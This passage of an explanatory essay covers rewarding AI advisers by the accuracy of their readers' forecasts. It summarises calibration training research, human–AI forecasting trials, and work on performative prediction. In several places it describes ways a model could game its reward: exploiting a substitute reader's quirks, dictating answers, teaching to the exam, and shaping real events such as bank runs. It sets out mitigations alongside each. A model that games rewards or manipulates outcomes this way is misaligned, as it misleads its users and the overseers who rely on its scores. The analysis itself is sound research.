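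The argument from limited human memory is also weaker for a language model, which has learnt from far more text than anyone could read. A beginner who predicted dozens of new experiments after a single lesson would probably have understood something general about people. GPT-4 might get the same score by combining many narrower patterns, so we would need to ask it more questions about interactions and unfamiliar situations to show that it had understood as much.

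## Judging or training the AI that did the teaching

GPT-4 can predict an experiment correctly without anyone learning anything from it. An adviser has a different job, which is to leave other people able to make predictions, so its mark should come from their forecasts. The simplest such mark is the improvement over people who had no lesson:

adviser's mark = average Brier score of untaught examinees − average Brier score of taught examinees.

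Both groups answer the same questions, which the examiner draws after the lesson. On the asthma subgroup question, untaught examinees might all say 50% and score 0.25, while taught examinees say 85%. If the adviser is right about mechanism A, the taught group's expected score is 0.13 and the adviser's mark is 0.12. If mechanism B is true, the taught group's expected score is 0.62 and the adviser's mark is −0.37. Teaching a convincing falsehood here lowers the adviser's mark about three times as much as teaching the truth raises it.

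As long as the adviser can't influence the untaught group or the outcome, a proper scoring rule gives it the same incentive as the examinee. Its expected mark is highest when the examinee states the probability the adviser actually believes. If the adviser is 70% sure of something, persuading the examinee to say 95% lowers the adviser's expected mark, because it raises the examinee's expected Brier score (lower is better) from 0.21 to 0.27.

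A low mark can mean that the adviser knew little or that it taught badly. To tell these apart, the examiner can ask the adviser for its own forecasts and keep them sealed. If the adviser's probability a is well calibrated and the examinee says r, the examinee's expected score is

(r − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first part measures what was lost in teaching, and the second measures the adviser's uncertainty. If the adviser gives a probability of 85% and the examinee gives 65%, teaching accounts for 0.04 of the score and the adviser's uncertainty for 0.13.

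A single comparison between two groups may be enough to judge an adviser, but to train one, developers have to score thousands of its explanations and adjust the model after each batch.

### Rewarding a model for its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model in this way. They call a model *linguistically calibrated* if people who read its text can make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. They started with Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, and repeated these steps:

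1. Pick a trivia question with a known answer, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's barrel of apples.
2. Have another language model turn the question into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
3. Have Llama write the paragraph.
4. Have a reader use the paragraph to give a probability to each possible answer.
5. Reward Llama according to the probability that the reader gave the true answer.

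If x is the question, z the paragraph and y the true answer, the reward is

R = ln f(x, z)_y,

where f(x, z)_y is the reader's probability for y after reading z. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, applied to the reader's forecast instead of the writer's.

In one paragraph, the trained model gave a 75% chance that the book was *Treasure Island*, 15% that it was *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% that it was *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% that it was something else. The answer is *Treasure Island*, so a reader who adopted these figures would give the model a reward of ln 0.75, or −0.29. If the answer had been *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the reward would have been −1.90. A paragraph that confidently named the wrong book could lead the reader to give the true answer no chance. The researchers counted any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so the reward could not fall below −9.2.

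This stage of training used 40,000 questions, too many for human readers, so Band and colleagues used two language models instead. One lists the answers that a paragraph offers, and the other assigns each a probability. Band and colleagues trained both models on forecasts by Anthropic's model Claude, which was instructed to rely on the paragraph and ignore its prior knowledge.

The substitute's probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so Llama could have earned a perfect reward with a paragraph that led the substitute to give every answer a probability of 1. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted five times the gap between the total and 1 from the reward. They also penalised Llama for drifting far from its original way of writing, since it might otherwise have learnt to exploit the substitute's quirks.

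Finally, human crowdworkers read paragraphs about 1,008 questions. The table compares three versions of Llama. Calibration error is the average gap between readers' confidence in their top answer and how often that answer was right.

| How the model was trained | Readers' top answer was right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for stating the correct answer | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Taught to express confidence, with no reward yet | 57.4% | 0.163 |
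| Taught to express confidence, then rewarded for the reader's forecast | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Compared with the reward for correct answers, the reward for readers' forecasts made readers better at knowing when to doubt the text, but hardly more often right. Most of the improvement in calibration came in an earlier stage of training, when the model learnt from summaries of eight drafts of the same paragraph. These summaries expressed more confidence in a claim if more of the drafts agreed on it. Calibration was worse on unfamiliar subjects. With an AI reader, the calibration error was 0.21 on science exam questions and 0.34 on biomedical ones, compared with 0.44 and 0.62 for the model rewarded for correct answers.

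The human test measured reading more than learning. The crowdworkers had the paragraph in front of them, took it literally and ignored their own knowledge. They also saw the true answer, because they had to say whether the answer the paragraph favoured was correct. Five of the 15 crowdworkers often disagreed with Claude's labels, and the researchers dropped them, which may have made people look more like the AI reader than they are. The model also had the reader's question in advance, because the request for each paragraph was a reworded version of it.

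Band and colleagues would ideally have rewarded the model for the results of people's real decisions. They judged this too difficult because they would have to trace what someone learnt from a text through to a later decision, then pass the reward back to the model. Trivia questions avoid this problem, but their answers are already known.

### Successors that use later events

Several newer projects do use later events, but they reward a model for its own forecasts. Chandak and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 of the questions they had written from news articles. Rewarding accuracy alone led to poor calibration, and the best of the three rewards they compared combined accuracy with the Brier score. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a similar reward, which adds a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to the mark for its answer's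 correctness.

*AlphaBet* (2026) trains an agent that looks for information and then forecasts events. The paper proves that the agent's shortfall from the best possible score is the sum of two gaps, one from information it failed to find and one from failing to turn what it found into an accurate probability. The agent does both jobs itself, whereas an adviser and an examinee divide them, and its reward depends on its own forecast.

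Real outcomes also make the reward noisier. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model for a single outcome can lead it to produce reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome. Even if the asthma drug works by mechanism A, a lesson about mechanism B would get the higher reward on the subgroup question 15% of the time. Developers therefore need to average over many separate events.

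Developers could combine the two approaches by using events that have already happened. They would have the adviser explain the subject using only earlier information, then give the explanation to a reader model whose training ended before the event. The reward would be immediate and would depend on a real outcome that the reader didn't know. The final test would still require human readers and future events, since an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person.

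### Two experiments with unknown answers

Researchers have also tested whether talking to an AI helps people forecast outcomes that nobody, or almost nobody, knows yet. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people answer six questions in November 2023 about figures for the end of that year, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble, the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean and the number of commercial flights worldwide.

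One group could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that was not allowed to make forecasts.

Participants' average error was 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. But when asked directly, the superforecasting assistant missed the true figures by 4% to 55%, while the overconfident one overshot them by 13% to 471%.

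Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty may itself have helped people think. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that even a bad number helps someone who has no idea of the scale. One question asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, and some participants seem to have given its price instead. The overconfident assistant's own figure was 57% too high, but it was on the right scale. The median forecast in the group using that assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the improvement was 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

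Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked 223 people, mostly students, to predict 24 results of a study on how people react to men and women who express anger at work. The researchers knew the results but had not published them. Participants first made forecasts unaided, then had 25 minutes to revise them with either a chatbot based on GPT-4 or a web search.

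| Help available | Median squared error before | Median squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Web search | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Only the improvement with the chatbot was statistically significant. That doesn't show that the chatbot helped more than the web, and a direct comparison of the two improvements was inconclusive (p = 0.11).

On its own, GPT-4 had a median error of 0.09. Someone who copied a typical set of its answers would have done much better than most participants did after talking to it. So participants evidently didn't copy everything, but copying a few numbers could still explain their small improvement.

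Neither experiment can show whether people learnt anything, because they had help while they answered. The forecast looks the same whether a person has understood an argument or copied a number. Schoenegger and colleagues asked participants to keep the assistant open throughout. Their control group also had a chatbot, so the study doesn't compare assisted people with unaided ones.

Copying an AI's forecasts now improves people's accuracy more than it did in 2023. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, notes that AI now forecasts geopolitical events better than people do. If researchers repeated these experiments with current models, participants' accuracy would probably rise by more, even if they learnt no more than participants did in 2023.

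### A trial that separates learning from copying

A better trial would remove the adviser before the exam and include a group that receives the adviser's numbers without the reasons behind them. The bridges with the corroding cable are one example. Inspectors close 40% of them where the roads are salted, but only 1% in a dry inland region.

The organisers randomly assign people to four groups. The last two columns give each group's expected Brier score on bridges with this cable if the adviser is right and everyone follows what they heard.

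| Group | Before the exam | During the exam | Salted roads | Dry region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | The adviser explains the corrosion | No help | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Numbers only | The adviser says "40% with this cable" and gives no reason | No help | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Untaught | A lesson of equal length on another subject | No help | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Assisted | The adviser explains the corrosion | The adviser stays available | 0.24 | 0.01 |

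The untaught group predicts 5%, the overall past frequency, for every bridge. On the salted roads, the taught group and the group with only the numbers both beat the untaught group. Only the dry region distinguishes the taught group from the group with only the numbers. The untaught group also does well there, by luck, so the exam needs bridges from both the salted roads and the dry region.

The assisted group works under the same conditions as in the two experiments. If it does much better than the taught group, most of the benefit disappears without the adviser.

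The examiner should draw the questions after the lesson and make sure that the adviser hasn't mentioned dry regions. The adviser should record its own forecasts, so that the organisers can tell poor teaching from poor knowledge. The organisers also need enough separate events. In the earlier comparison between an adviser and a textbook, with 50 people per group and 200 questions, an expected gap of 0.04 equalled two standard errors. Doubling both numbers gives about an 80% chance of observing a gap of at least two standard errors.

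### Handing over answers and teaching to the exam

If the adviser knows the questions in advance, it gets the highest reward by giving the examinee a list of its own forecasts. An explanation can only do worse, because the examinee might misunderstand or misapply it, and the reward doesn't favour understanding as such.

Armstrong's safeguard, a late draw from a large pool, changes the calculation. Suppose an examinee can memorise 30 forecasts in an hour, each worth 0.12 if its question comes up, while an hour of explanation improves every forecast by 0.04. With a pool of N questions, memorising has an expected value of

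30 × 0.12 / N = 3.6 / N

per question asked. The two lessons are equally profitable with a pool of 90 questions. With 60 questions, the adviser does better by dictating answers, and with 900 it earns ten times as much by explaining.

A large pool of questions doesn't stop the adviser from teaching only the topics that are likely to come up. Suppose 90% of the questions are about asthma attacks and 10% are about side effects, and an hour of teaching on either topic improves forecasts on that topic by 0.04. An hour on attacks then adds 0.036 to the adviser's expected mark and an hour on side effects adds 0.004, so the adviser never mentions side effects. Drawing the questions late doesn't help, because the adviser only needs to know the proportions, which it can learn from past exams.

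The examiner can correct this by giving rare but important questions more weight. If each question about side effects counts nine times as much, the two hours are worth the same. The marking remains proper if the examiner fixes the weights in advance. But somebody still has to decide what is important, a problem that Armstrong's exam also left unsolved.

Weights can't help with questions that resolve too late to be scored. An adviser loses no reward by ignoring the drug's effect on heart disease 40 years later, or by saying something false and reassuring about it. If developers train a model on this reward alone, its explanations may become very good for outcomes that can be measured quickly, but nothing in the training will correct its explanations of other outcomes.

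### Making predictions come true

An adviser can also improve its mark by changing the events that the examinees predict. Suppose a charity's chance of meeting a fundraising target depends on the public forecast. If the forecast is 60%, the real chance is 60%. Each additional ten percentage points in the forecast attracts enough donors to raise the real chance by four points.

| Forecast | Real chance | Expected Brier score |
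|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.240 |

Only the 60% forecast is honest, but a forecast of 80% gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score. That score is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), where r is the forecast and q is the real chance that results from it. Normally the forecaster can't change the second term. Here, exaggerating makes the outcome more certain, which lowers the second term by more than the inaccuracy raises the first.

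Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem is general. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after it has influenced the event. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only fixed point doesn't get the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

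The errors can be large. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen kinds of influence, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. (This is the square root of the sum of the squared errors for the five outcomes.)

Even honest forecasts can be dangerous when more than one would be accurate. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecast that leads to panic scores as well as one that keeps readers calm, and only the uncertain forecast in between scores worse.

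For yes/no questions, the examiner can design a proper scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the stakes must vary enormously, so that an error near 67% might cost millions of dollars and the same error near 50% only a few cents. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee this accuracy, and the unavoidable error grows with the forecaster's influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) earlier proposed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model of yes/no forecasts with audits.

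An adviser has more ways to influence events than a forecaster who publishes a number. Keeping the examinees' forecasts secret stops other people from reacting to them, but the examinees have heard the lesson and may act on it. If an AI teaches thousands of doctors that a drug will soon be the standard treatment, they may prescribe it and make the prediction true.

### Keeping outcomes beyond the adviser's influence

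A late draw weakens this incentive because the adviser doesn't know which events will count. In the charity example, exaggerating improves the expected score by 0.008. An adviser that can influence 30 events in a pool of 6,000 would gain only 0.00004 per question on average. This small gain is less reassuring for an AI that talks to millions of people, because one change in what it tells them could shift many events at once.

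Questions about outcomes the adviser can't affect are safer. The sealed results of finished experiments are ideal, because nothing in the lesson can change them. Past events are also ideal for training, if the reader doesn't know how they ended. Share prices, product sales and elections are poor choices for an adviser with many users. If the questions must be about future events, a short horizon leaves the adviser less time to influence them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites COVID-19 forecasters who looked only a short time ahead because they expected that new health measures would hardly affect the figures by then.

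They also use COVID-19 to show that an accurate forecast may not exist. Suppose the government introduces social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and that distancing always works. A forecast above 50% then leads to few infections and a lower one leads to many, so neither is accurate. Two conditional forecasts avoid this problem by predicting many infections without distancing and few with it. Both are correct whatever the government does.

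Conditional forecasts make accuracy possible, but Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules still don't generally reward it. The forecaster can influence which condition occurs and therefore which forecast the examiner scores, as when the hospital chooses between two drugs.

One of their solutions is to score only the forecast's inaccuracy, (r − q)², so that making the event more predictable earns nothing. The examiner doesn't know q, but can estimate the inaccuracy if the same event happens twice, independently and under the same conditions. If y₁ and y₂ are the two outcomes, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, the score is

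(r − y₁)(r − y₂),

which equals (r − q)² on average. In the charity example, a forecast of 60% now has an expected score of 0 and a forecast of 80% has one of 0.014, so honesty is best again. The drawback is that most public events happen only once. The rule also gives all three honest forecasts about the bank the same expected score of 0, so it removes any reward for causing a panic but doesn't penalise one either.

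Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing the training method instead. At each step, the model's forecast is adjusted to fit the outcomes that its previous forecast produced, ignoring how the new forecast will change them. If the charity's forecast starts at 80%, the real chance is 68%, so the next forecast is 68%. That lowers the real chance to 63%, and the forecasts continue to approach 60%. In the bank example, the final forecast would depend on the starting one, so the developers would still have to check whether training had settled on the calm outcome or the panic.
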